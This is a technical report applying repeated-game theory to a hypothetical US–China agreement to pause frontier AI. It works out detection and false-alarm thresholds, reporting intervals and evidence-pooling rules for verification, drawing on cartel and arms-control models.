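# How accurate monitoring must be for AI restraint to hold: threshold results from repeated-game models

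## The question and the game theory behind it

An agreement between rival powers to hold back the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, would share the main weakness of all arms control, which is that no court or police force can compel the parties to comply. It could last only if it were self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by complying than by violating. Monitoring matters because a side has less to gain from a secret advance if it expects its rival to notice and respond. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have models that quantify this effect. If two powers agreed to pause frontier AI, how likely would detection of a secret advance have to be before each preferred to keep to the pause?

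In this report, restraint means keeping to an agreed limit on frontier AI development. A violation is a secret advance past the limit while the other side keeps to it.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. One copy lists 1,171 names, and the think tank IFP puts the number above 1,300. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted the option to slow down and did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their stated reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

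Governments have gone less far. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would go on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Bessent, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains that agreement,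 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres.

Proposals inside the United States are more specific, but they concern domestic law. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). At the start of December 2026, Washington and Beijing have a way to talk about AI but no common limit on its development. IFP recommends that the US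 government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### One round of the game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is one of many accounts that call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two sides choose at the same time whether to restrain or advance. A side's payoff is W if both restrain, B if it advances while the other restrains, N if both advance, and S if it restrains while the other advances. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when B > W > N > S. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, uses the numbers below.

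| One side's payoff | The other side restrains | The other side advances |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | W = 2 | S = −1 |
| It advances | B = 3 | N = 0 |

If one side expects the other to restrain, advancing yields a payoff of 3 and restraining yields 2. If it expects the other to advance, advancing yields 0 and restraining yields −1. Advancing is better in both cases, so both sides advance and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had restrained. Promising beforehand to restrain doesn't change this, because the payoffs stay the same. Monitoring doesn't help either, because a game with one round has no later round in which to respond to a violation by withholding restraint.

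Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country picks either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. Each payoff is therefore an average over winning and losing the race, and a country has to weigh the advantage of being first against the added danger of haste. The two countries can end up in an equilibrium that both would gain by leaving together.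 The baseline strategy is slower, safer development, not a pause, so the payoffs of a pause might differ.

AI may not have this payoff order, for two reasons. The first is that B may not exceed W. A government that secretly builds a system it cannot control harms itself along with everyone else, and if it thinks this likely enough, it prefers W to B. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would restrain itself if it were confident that the other would, so monitoring would serve to reassure rather than deter. Similarly, Abraham and colleagues find that when the perceived harm from AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

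The size of S also matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American companies slowed, their followers would have less to learn from, so the United States would lose less of its lead than many people assume. The smaller loss might even bring S above N for the leading side. This is a serious argument for moderate slowing, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, or delays before release. It is weaker for a full stop lasting years, because a rival that keeps working would eventually close any finite lead.

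### Repetition and the trigger strategy

Two governments that agree on a pause will keep dealing with each other. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same two sides play many times and remember what happened before. Each side can then base its next move on what the other has done.

The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. It is below 1 because people and governments care less about later benefits than present ones, and because there may be no next period if a government falls or one side wins the race permanently. If a government gives next year 95% of the weight of this year and expects a 90% chance that the contest will still be open by then, its yearly δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86 (own arithmetic).

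The simplest way to use the future is a trigger strategy: comply until an alarm, then race, for ever or for a set time. Wolitzky uses the common name "grim trigger" for the version that lasts for ever. Suppose both sides follow it and monitoring is perfect, so that each sees at the end of every period exactly what the other did. A side that complies for ever collects W in each period, which is worth

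W + δW + δ²W + … = W / (1 − δ).

A side that violates collects B once. The other side sees it and races from the next period on, and the violator's best reply is to race as well. It gets N for ever after, so the violation is worth

B + δN / (1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good if W / (1 − δ) ≥ B + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives W ≥ (1 − δ)B + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives the perfect-monitoring condition:

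**δ ≥ (B − W) / (B − N).**

A side that considers violating later will face the same calculation then, so the condition applies at every date. The threat is also credible, because neither side acts against its own interest by carrying it out. Once one side starts racing permanently, the other does better by racing than by restraining alone, since N is larger than S.

With the payoffs from the table, the condition is δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 0), or one third. A patient side with δ = 0.9 gets 2 / 0.1 = 20 from complying and 3 from violating. A side with δ = 0.25 gets about 2.67 from complying, so violating, at 3, is better (own arithmetic; Wolitzky uses these payoffs for a shorter game).

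The same condition can be written with the temptation ratio g = (B − W) / (W − N), the gain from an unanswered violation divided by what is lost each period if restraint collapses. It then reads δ ≥ g / (1 + g). In the example g is one half. If the unanswered violation is worth more and everything else stays the same, the patience that restraint requires rises quickly at first and then creeps towards 1:

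| Payoff from an unanswered violation, B | Temptation ratio, g | Smallest δ at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 |

(Own arithmetic, with W = 2, N = 0 and perfect monitoring.)

Even with perfect monitoring, the government above, with δ = 0.86, could keep to a pause when B is 10 but not when B is 20. If a violation is tempting enough, or the contest is likely enough to end soon, certain detection one period later does not deter it.

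Racing for a limited time can be enough to deter a violation. If the sides race for T periods and then return to restraint, the violator loses W − N, discounted, in each of those periods, and the condition becomes g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δᵀ. When g is 0.5, a single period of racing deters a side whose δ is at least 0.5. When g is 4 and δ is 0.9, the race must last at least six periods (own arithmetic). Wolitzky also analyzes a forgiving strategy in which a side that races returns to restraint, with some probability, after it sees the other restrain. The violator must then be willing to restrain for a while against a racing rival, so the condition depends on S, unlike the condition for the permanent trigger. Under the forgiving strategy, δ must be at least g / (1 + g) and at least l / (1 + l), where l = (N − S) / (W − N).

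The models assume an infinite future for mathematical convenience, but restraint does require some future. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to restrain in it. The last round then cannot reward good conduct in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out restraint in every earlier round. A pause with a published end date seems vulnerable to this problem. Restraint can still hold if something after the end depends on how the sides behaved. In Wolitzky's example, the sides play the prisoner's dilemma once and then a second game in which they can settle on a good outcome, worth 3 to each, or a poor one, worth 1. If they settle on the good outcome only after mutual restraint, complying brings 2 + 3 = 5 and violating brings 3 + 1 = 4, so restraint holds in a game of only two rounds. For an AI pause, the terms on which development restarts could play the role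 of the second game.

### When monitoring is imperfect

Under perfect monitoring, each side learns exactly what the other did at the end of every period. Under imperfect monitoring, it gets only a signal, such as a count of chips or an inspector's report on a data centre, that depends on the other side's conduct but doesn't fully reveal it. The simplest signal is an alarm that either sounds or stays silent. The detection probability q is the chance that a violation triggers the alarm within one reporting period, and the false-alarm probability f is the chance that it sounds in a period when both sides complied. Perfect monitoring is the case where q is 1 and f is 0.

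If monitoring misses a violation (q below 1), the violator gets B for another period and can continue, so the threat of a race deters it only in proportion to the chance that the race comes. False alarms harm sides that comply. When both sides follow the permanent trigger and f is 5% per period, restraint collapses after 20 periods on average even if nobody violates it (own arithmetic). The sides cannot simply agree to ignore such alarms, even when both are fairly sure that no one cheated, because ignored alarms would not deter real violations. Accuracy therefore depends on both q and f, and a system that raises q by sounding an alarm at every anomaly may make an agreement worse because it also raises f.

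Even if a violation is certain to be reported, a late report lets the violator collect B in the meantime, and in a technological race that delay may be long enough for the violation to succeed. The response window w is the time within which a violation must be detected for the other side to still be able to respond.

The last kind of imperfection is that the two sides may not see the same monitoring result. A finding is public when both sides see it and accept it as the same result. Much of what states know about each other comes from their own intelligence and stays private. If one side starts to race because of evidence its rival has not seen, the rival may take the response for an unprovoked violation. Also, in an equilibrium where both sides are supposed to comply, a side that alone sees a suspicious sign has reason to dismiss it as noise and do nothing. Wolitzky shows that if both sides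 reason this way and their private signals are unrelated, the deterrent disappears, even when errors are rare.

Patience can make up for poor monitoring to some extent. Wolitzky reports a general result, from work with Sugaya, on the ratio of monitoring precision to 1 − δ, where precision measures how much the pattern of signals under a violation differs from the pattern under compliance. When the ratio is small, the sides behave almost as if there were no future. Cooperation is possible when it is large, which the two proved for signals that everyone sees. In an AI pause, the sooner governments expect the race to be decided, the lower their δ and the better the monitoring has to be.

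### What a threshold says

A monitoring threshold is the lowest monitoring accuracy at which restraint can be an equilibrium under a model's assumptions. At or above that accuracy, neither side gains by violating if it expects the other to comply and to respond to violations as the equilibrium strategy prescribes.

Meeting the threshold does not guarantee that restraint will hold. In the same example, with δ at 0.9 and perfect monitoring, far above the required one third, suppose each side expects the other to race whatever happens. A side that restrains then gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by racing, and it gains nothing later, so both race, as each expected. Better monitoring cannot remove this second equilibrium. Gan (2026) finds the same in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of a pause between two AI powers, where cooperation is "supportable" under stated conditions but mutual racing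 also remains an equilibrium. Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each government believes about the other, and negotiation may change those beliefs.

The number also depends on payoffs the modeller has to assume. Raising B from 3 to 10 increased the smallest δ from 0.33 to 0.80, and no one has measured what an unanswered lead in AI would be worth to Washington or Beijing.

Missing a threshold means different things in different models. Under perfect monitoring, unbroken mutual restraint is impossible unless δ ≥ (B − W) / (B − N). Each side can always secure at least N by racing, so the harshest possible punishment is a payoff of N in every later period. If that doesn't deter a side from racing, no other threat will. With imperfect monitoring, many published thresholds apply to only one kind of strategy, often a trigger set off by a single alarm. Another rule, such as one that pools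 evidence from several periods before anyone responds, may sustain restraint with monitoring too weak for the single-alarm trigger.

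## How accurate detection must be when cheating pays period by period

To replace perfect monitoring with the imperfect kind, suppose that each period ends with one public finding, which contains an alarm with probability q after a violation and f after mutual restraint. Both sides follow the permanent trigger strategy. A violation earns the violator B for one period and leaves the contest open, so a rival that learns of it can still respond. (A violation that wins the race outright needs a different calculation.)

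### The threshold for a single alarm

Permanent racing is worth N in every period. Let V be what the agreement adds to that, counted from the start of a period, for a side that expects both to comply. The current period adds W − N. The agreement survives into the next period with probability 1 − f, and the next period has weight δ, so

V = (W − N) + δ(1 − f)V, which gives V = (W − N) / [1 − δ(1 − f)].

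A side that violates for one period and then complies again gets B − N now, but the agreement survives only with probability 1 − q. Compliance is at least as good if

(W − N) + δ(1 − f)V ≥ (B − N) + δ(1 − q)V.

Collecting the terms in V leaves δ(q − f)V ≥ B − W. On the left is the expected loss from violating: the extra chance of an alarm, multiplied by the discounted value of the agreement. On the right is the gain. Substituting for V and dividing by W − N gives the threshold:

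**q ≥ f + g[1 − δ(1 − f)] / δ.**

A side might plan to violate in every period until an alarm sounds. That plan is worth (B − N) / [1 − δ(1 − q)] more than permanent racing. Comparing this with V gives the same inequality, so detection accurate enough to deter short violations also deters long ones.

Without false alarms, the threshold falls to q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ. Setting q = 1 gives the perfect-monitoring condition, δ ≥ g/(1 + g). The table shows the required q for a side with δ = 0.9.

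| Temptation ratio, g | No false alarms | f = 0.05 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.86 | none suffices |

(Own arithmetic. In the last cell the formula gives 1.16, and no probability can exceed 1.)

The required detection rate can be surprisingly low. With δ = 0.9, g = 1 and no false alarms, a monitoring system that misses eight violations out of nine still deters. The violator gains B − W once but risks losing an agreement whose discounted future value is nine periods of W − N, so a one-in-nine chance of losing it cancels the gain. The required rate depends heavily on patience: if δ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, with g = 1 and f = 0.05, the required q rises from 0.21 to 0.53 (own arithmetic).

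### What false alarms cost

The effect of false alarms is easier to see after rearranging the threshold:

q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ + (1 + g)f.

Each percentage-point increase in the false-alarm probability raises the required detection probability by 1 + g percentage points, or six points when g = 5.

One of the 1 + g points is needed because an alarm deters only if it is more likely after a violation than after compliance. If q and f were both 0.5, violating would be no more likely to set off an alarm than complying. The other g points are needed because false alarms shorten the life of the agreement. With δ = 0.9, its value V falls from 10 times W − N without false alarms to 6.9 times at f = 0.05 and 5.3 times at f = 0.1 (own arithmetic). A violator therefore has less to lose, and sides that comply lose about a third to a half of the agreement's potential value.

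Restraint fails if false alarms are too frequent, even when every violation is detected. Setting q = 1 and solving for f gives the highest false-alarm probability at which the trigger strategy still sustains restraint. At δ = 0.9, it is about 44% per period when g = 1 and about 7% when g = 5 (own arithmetic). With g = 5, a monitoring system that caught every violation but wrongly accused someone in one period out of ten could not sustain restraint.

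### Racing for a limited time

Permanent racing is a harsh answer to an alarm that may be false. Suppose that the sides race for T periods after an alarm and then return to restraint. An alarm no longer destroys the whole of V. It delays V by T periods, which costs (1 − δᵀ)V. The value of the agreement becomes

V = (W − N) / [1 − δ + δf(1 − δᵀ)],

and the condition for compliance, δ(q − f)(1 − δᵀ)V ≥ B − W, becomes

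**q ≥ (1 + g)f + g(1 − δ) / [δ(1 − δᵀ)].**

As T grows, δᵀ goes to zero and the condition returns to the one for permanent racing. With q = 1 and f = 0 it becomes the earlier condition for a limited race under perfect monitoring. The term (1 + g)f doesn't contain T at all, so a shorter race does nothing to reduce the extra detection that false alarms require. It only raises the other term. A shorter race does make the agreement worth more to sides that comply:

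| Length of the race, T | Required q | Share of W − N kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | none suffices | – |
| 2 | 0.68 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 77% |
| for ever | 0.21 | 69% |

(Own arithmetic, with δ = 0.9, g = 1 and f = 0.05. The last column weights periods by the discount factor.)

Better detection thus allows a gentler response. The best choice is the shortest race that still deters, and the remaining cost is then easy to calculate. Let L be what a side loses when a race breaks out. If the race is only just long enough, δ(q − f)L = B − W. Sides that comply suffer L with probability f in each period, at a discounted cost of δfL. Dividing one expression by the other shows that each side's average payoff is

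W − (B − W) / (q/f − 1).

Once the sides are patient enough for the agreement to work at all, their losses from false alarms depend on the temptation to cheat and on the ratio of q to f. Being more patient than that does not change the losses.

The calculation assumes that after T periods of racing, the game is unchanged and both sides can return to the same limit. Tariffs and prices can return to their old levels, but a model trained during the race would still exist afterward.

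### Price wars without cheating

This reasoning comes from the study of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output but cannot see one another's production, only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. If the price drops below an agreed trigger level, every firm returns to its ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then restricts output again. Their formula for the value of the cartel matches the one above, with the probability of a price below the trigger in place of f.

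In their equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. Price wars still break out, as a regular part of a working cartel. Economists had usually read them as signs that a cartel had collapsed or that firms were fighting off a new competitor. By the same logic, a spell of racing after an alarm would not show that an AI agreement had failed or that anyone had broken it.

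Green and Porter illustrate the timing with an industry that receives price data once a week. If the trigger has a 2.5% chance of going off each week and the price war lasts ten weeks, there is about one war a year, and the firms collude four fifths of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter call this only presumptive evidence and say that restrictive assumptions severely limit where their model applies directly.

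They also report that firms in such a cartel do best by restricting output less than a monopolist would. Giving up some profit in good times weakens the temptation to cheat, so price wars can be rarer or shorter. A limit that allows some AI development might have the same advantage over a full pause, if it reduced the gain from violating more than it reduced the value of restraint.

Riezman's *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* uses a similar model for two countries that agree on low tariffs but cannot fully observe each other's trade protection. Neither country cheats, yet random shocks set off spells of high tariffs. When the countries respond to a different signal, the terms of trade, cooperation disappears. The choice of what to monitor can therefore matter as much as the severity of the response.

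### Which readings should count as an alarm

Monitoring usually gives a reading, such as an estimate of a data centre's electricity use, rather than a yes or no, and the sides have to decide which readings count as an alarm. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a violation raises the true level by three standard errors. If the alarm line lies two standard errors above the permitted level, the false-alarm rate f is about 2.3% and the detection probability q is about 84%. Raising the line lowers both, but f falls much faster proportionally.

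Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986) showed that the best symmetric equilibria in the Green–Porter model need only two sets of prices and two output levels. Their *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) generalised the method using "self-generating" sets of payoffs, in which the players can achieve every payoff by one period of play followed by a payoff from the same set. Some of the best equilibria have a "bang-bang" property, in which play after each period moves to one extreme or the other. For two powers under an agreement, this means either continuing with full restraint or switching to the worst outcome, with no graded responses. A low alarm line with a mild response is usually worse than a high line with a severe one, because the extra readings that trigger alarms are the ones that least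 distinguish violation from compliance.

In the example, with δ = 0.9, g = 1 and permanent racing, the line can be set as high as about 4.2 standard errors and still deter violations. At that level the system catches only 11% of violations in any one period and raises a false alarm about once in 80,000 periods. At g = 5 the line can be no higher than about 2.8 standard errors, where the system catches about 57% of violations and raises a false alarm about once in 420 periods (own arithmetic).

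These results assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes large ones extremely rare. A broken sensor, a forged document or an analyst's mistake could cause a large error far more often than once in 80,000 periods. Raising the line beyond a certain point would then reduce detection without preventing many false alarms.

Could a cleverer rule succeed where the single alarm fails? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a bound that covers every equilibrium, including those that pool evidence over many periods:

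gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

For a single alarm, the measure of detectability is (q − f)² / [f(1 − f)]. Payoff variance is how much a side's payoff changes over the course of play. It matters because signals must affect future payoffs to deter cheating, so errors in the signals will sometimes lower payoffs when nobody cheated.

When q = 0.9, f = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and g = 5, the single-alarm trigger fails. If the sides only ever restrain together or race together, and restrain for a share s of the time, the bound becomes g² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × detectability × (1 − s). They must then race at least 39% of the time, with early periods weighted more heavily than late ones (own arithmetic). The bound rules out a lasting pause with this detector, but it doesn't settle whether any rule could achieve restraint the other 61% of the time.

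### Alarms that name the violator

In the Green–Porter model a low price doesn't show which firm overproduced, so the only available response hurts all of them. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows how much players can lose as a result. In its prisoner's dilemma the bad signal has a probability of 0.1 when both players cooperate and 0.2 when one defects. If the players do not randomise, their payoffs can total at most 2, however patient they are. The formula for the best limited race gives the same total. With W = 2, B = 3 and q/f = 2, each side averages 2 − 1 = 1, half of what unbroken restraint would bring (own arithmetic). Players who randomise can do slightly better, since occasional defection makes the signals more informative, but the paper finds that this advantage disappears unless the players know the discount factor precisely.

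Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give conditions under which patient players can avoid such losses. The main one is that a deviation by one player must never produce the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another. If so, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. Near-full cooperation is then possible despite imperfect signals, because a penalty can transfer value from the likely violator to the other player without destroying it.

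A simple version shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an alarm names one side, and that this side then makes a concession worth P to the other, for example by giving up computing power or opening more sites to inspectors. Let f now be the chance that a particular side is named although it complied. The concession deters if δ(q − f)P ≥ B − W. The named side will make it only if P is no larger than the value of keeping the agreement, which is (W − N)/(1 − δ), because each side receives false-alarm concessions as often as it makes them. Together the two conditions give

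q ≥ f + g(1 − δ)/δ.

Each one-point increase in the false-alarm probability f now raises the required detection probability q by one point instead of 1 + g points. At δ = 0.9, g = 5 and f = 0.1, a q of 0.66 is enough, whereas no detector could support the joint trigger at these values (own arithmetic).

The calculation assumes that one side gains as much from a concession as the other loses by making it, which is doubtful for inspections or lost computing time. Concessions also give each side a reason to fabricate evidence against the other. Still, identifying the cheater should be easier in an AI agreement than in a cartel, since an inspection of a particular data centre reveals who runs it. It is harder with indirect evidence, such as an unexplained shortage of advanced chips on the world market.

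### Arms races observed with error

In the 1980s, *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, examined similar problems in arms races. It considered how far unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow a race when states face imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, problems of control and deliberate misrepresentation. Problems of control would matter for AI as well. If a company exceeded the limit without its government's knowledge, an alarm would be accurate, but in the model it would work like a false one, because the threat of a race cannot deter a decision that the government never made.

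Downs and Rocke's article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulates tacit bargaining, in which states try to influence each other through actions instead of words. Their later book (1990) also deals with this subject. In the simulation, two states are already arming at the rate each finds best for itself, and one can make a cooperative gesture by arming less. The other may match the gesture, ignore it and continue its build-up, or answer with a smaller gesture. The first state doesn't know which response to expect, so the simulation compares its options under different beliefs about the rival. It also includes a bias in what the states perceive. Downs and Rocke remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would be "historically naive".

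Bias does different damage from random error. In the electricity example, suppose one side's readings of the other are too high by one standard error. This raises the detection probability from 84% to 98%, but it also raises the false-alarm probability from 2.3% to 16%. With δ = 0.9 and g = 5, the unbiased system passes the threshold because it needs a q of 0.69. The biased system would need 1.51, so restraint fails (own arithmetic). If both sides knew about the bias, they could raise the alarm line to offset it, but a side that trusts its own readings has no reason to agree.

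### Would both sides act on an alarm they believe to be false?

The trigger strategy requires governments to respond to alarms that both sides know are false, since nobody violates in equilibrium. Green and Porter ask why firms in a cartel with a perfect record would not ignore a low price. They answer that the record depends on firms responding to low prices, and that no firm gains by returning to restraint alone while the others compete.

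This answer covers only one side acting alone. Two governments can talk, and both would be better off if they called off the race. If they expect to do so after every alarm, the threat of a race no longer deters cheating. Real governments would be only slightly less certain than the players in the model that an alarm was false. If a government puts the chance of a violation in any period at 1%, with q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, then after an alarm it should put the chance that its rival cheated at only about 15% (own arithmetic), so it would have good reason to listen to an explanation.

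How much damage this does depends on the temptation. Let c be the chance that the sides actually race after an alarm instead of settling the matter. The threshold for permanent racing then becomes

q ≥ (1 + g)f + g(1 − δ)/(δc).

With δ = 0.9, f = 0.05 and q = 0.9, restraint at g = 1 requires the sides to act on at least 14% of alarms (c ≥ 0.14), so they could talk their way out of responding to about six in seven. At g = 5 they would have to act on at least 93% (own arithmetic). The objection therefore goes from weak to nearly decisive as the gain from an unanswered violation rises.

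One remedy is to replace the race with the concession described above. Both sides gain from cancelling a race, but the side receiving a concession has no reason to agree to cancel it.

A follow-up investigation can also make restraint possible. Suppose that an alarm with q = 0.9 and f = 0.1 leads to an inspection that clears 90% of the innocent and, by mistake, 10% of violators. The probability that an alarm stands is then 0.81 after a violation and 0.01 after compliance. At g = 5, the required q falls from an impossible 1.16 to 0.62 (own arithmetic), which is below 0.81, so restraint can hold. The inspection makes the threat more accurate because it drops alarms only when new evidence clears the accused side. Dropping an alarm because that side has always complied would remove the threat.

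## How often to report and who must see the results

The thresholds above are for a given period length, but the designers of an agreement would choose that length and who sees each result. Both choices affect how accurate the detectors have to be.

### Alarms that can come at any moment

Suppose every alarm reaches both sides at once. Alarms arrive at an average rate of μ per year during a violation and λ per year while both sides comply. W, B and N are now payoffs per year, and each side discounts the future at the yearly rate r. As before, the first alarm starts a permanent race.

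Compliance brings W − N a year more than racing. Discounting shrinks that stream at rate r and the risk of a false alarm shrinks it at rate λ, so it is worth (W − N)/(r + λ). A side that violates until the first alarm gets B − N a year more than racing, a stream worth (B − N)/(r + μ). Compliance is at least as good if

(W − N)/(r + λ) ≥ (B − N)/(r + μ).

Since (B − N)/(W − N) equals 1 + g, this simplifies to r + μ ≥ (1 + g)(r + λ), or

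**μ ≥ λ + g(r + λ).**

With g = 5, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the required rate is 0.05 + 5 × 0.15 = 0.8 alarms a year. A detector that takes 15 months on average to flag a violation is good enough if it raises a false alarm only once in 20 years.

If the same detector reports once a year, the yearly discount factor is about 0.905 and the chance of a false alarm in a year is 4.9%, so the period-by-period threshold requires a detection probability of 0.82. A year of violation produces at least one alarm with probability 1 − e^(−μ), which reaches 0.82 when μ is about 1.7 (own arithmetic). Yearly reporting therefore needs a detector more than twice as sensitive.

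The difference arises because alarms have to wait for the report. At 0.8 alarms a year, continuous reporting gives a violator an expected 15 months before its rival responds. Yearly reporting gives it 22 months, because an alarm in February has no effect until December. When both sides comply, the same wait lengthens the agreement's expected life only from 20 years to 20.5. The delay therefore helps a violator far more than a complying side, and under yearly reporting only a more sensitive detector can bring the violator's expected time back to about 15 months.

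Reporting more often lowers the required rate, to 0.90 alarms a year with quarterly reports and 0.83 with monthly ones, but there is little to gain from reporting more often than monthly. Once the interval exceeds about fourteen and a half months, no detector is sensitive enough, because even certain detection at the next report comes too late (own arithmetic).

### When frequent reporting hurts

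With perfect monitoring, more frequent reports work like greater patience. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this equivalence fails when signals are noisy. A lower interest rate still always helps cooperation, but when the rate is already low, shortening either the period over which actions stay fixed or the delay before accumulated information is reported makes cooperation harder.

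How often to report depends largely on whether the signal is an alarm, which a violation makes more likely, or a confirmation, which compliance makes more likely. An audit that matches every chip in a data centre to its usage logs is a confirmation. Suppose such audits succeed 12 times a year on average, at irregular moments, if a side complies, and never if it violates. If the sides race whenever a month passes without a confirmation, they will do so after 37% of the months in which everyone complied, and the agreement soon collapses. If they wait half a year instead, the chance of seeing no confirmation despite full compliance is only 0.25% (own arithmetic).

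Waiting works only if the results also stay secret in the meantime. Suppose the rule requires one successful audit a year and both sides learn of each success immediately. A side that passes in January can then violate safely until December. If nobody learns the results before the end of the year, that side cannot know whether it has already passed.

Readings that drift continuously, such as estimates of electricity use, cause a different problem. *Impossibility of collusion under imperfect monitoring with flexible production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two firms that sell identical goods and choose quantities. In this model, collusion is impossible when noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly, even if they can pay each other compensation. In the 2004 version of the paper, the variance of the noise is inversely proportional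 to the length of the interval, so the reading for a short interval is nearly all noise, and a firm that reacts to every reading reacts mostly to noise.

The table compares three detectors when g = 5 and r = 0.1. The first raises 1.2 alarms a year under violation and 0.05 under compliance. The second is the audit above. The third gives a reading with bell-curve errors, and a year-long violation shifts its yearly average by three standard errors. Each cell shows how much of the value of unbroken restraint the sides keep under a permanent trigger.

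| Reporting interval | Alarms | Confirmations | Continuous readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 67% | fails | fails |
| Three months | 67% | 34% | 79% |
| Six months | 67% | 95% | 94% |
| One year | fails | nearly 100% | 98% |
| Two years | fails | fails | fails |
| Upper limit if violations can be brief | 91% | 79% | 72% |

(Own arithmetic. For readings, the alarm line is the highest that still deters.)

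The upper rows assume that a side either violates for a whole interval or not at all, which makes long intervals look better than they are. The last row drops that assumption and applies the bound of Sugaya and Wolitzky to sides that only restrain together or race together. When intervals are very short, the detectability of a violation within one interval shrinks in proportion to the interval's length, and so does 1 − δ. The length therefore cancels out, and the result depends on how much information the detector yields per year compared with r. The bound covers public and private signals, and even an arrangement in which a neutral mediator sees everything and the sides see nothing, so no way of delaying or sealing the results can do better than the bound.

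Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that patient enough players can cooperate even under continuous noise if signals are public and track each player separately. The price in the collusion model does not track each firm separately, because it depends only on the firms' total output.

### Pooling evidence

Sides that receive frequent results can use a review strategy, in which they collect results over many periods before deciding how to respond. Pooling results makes the evidence more reliable because independent errors tend to cancel. It can also help with alarms. For the alarm detector in the table, requiring two alarms in a year instead of one raises the ratio of detections to false alarms from 14 to about 280 (own arithmetic).

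The weakness of pooling is that each violation has less effect on a review's outcome. According to Wolitzky, a review can usefully last up to about 1/(1 − δ) periods, and a single violation changes its outcome with a probability of at most about the square root of 1 − δ, or about one in ten at δ = 0.99. For the continuous readings in the table, half-yearly reviews with an alarm line 1.9 standard errors above the permitted level deter violations of four months or longer but not those of one to three months (own arithmetic). Whether this matters depends on how much a side could achieve in three months.

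A sequential test keeps a running score instead of relying on fixed reviews. The score rises with evidence of a violation and falls with evidence of compliance, and crossing a threshold triggers an alarm. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds repeated-game strategies on such tests. Its players agree to choose among actions at random in fixed proportions, and each sees the other's actions but not the proportions the other actually uses. The noise therefore comes from the randomising, not from faulty sensors, but the statistical problem is similar.

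Their "anytime" version sets the threshold for punishment so that the chance of ever punishing a player who complied stays below a chosen level, however long the game lasts. A lower level slows detection, so players must be more patient. Ignoring false alarms, δ raised to the power of the expected delay must be at least (B − W)/(B − N) in this report's notation. With g = 5 and r = 0.1, the expected delay can be at most 1.8 years (own arithmetic).

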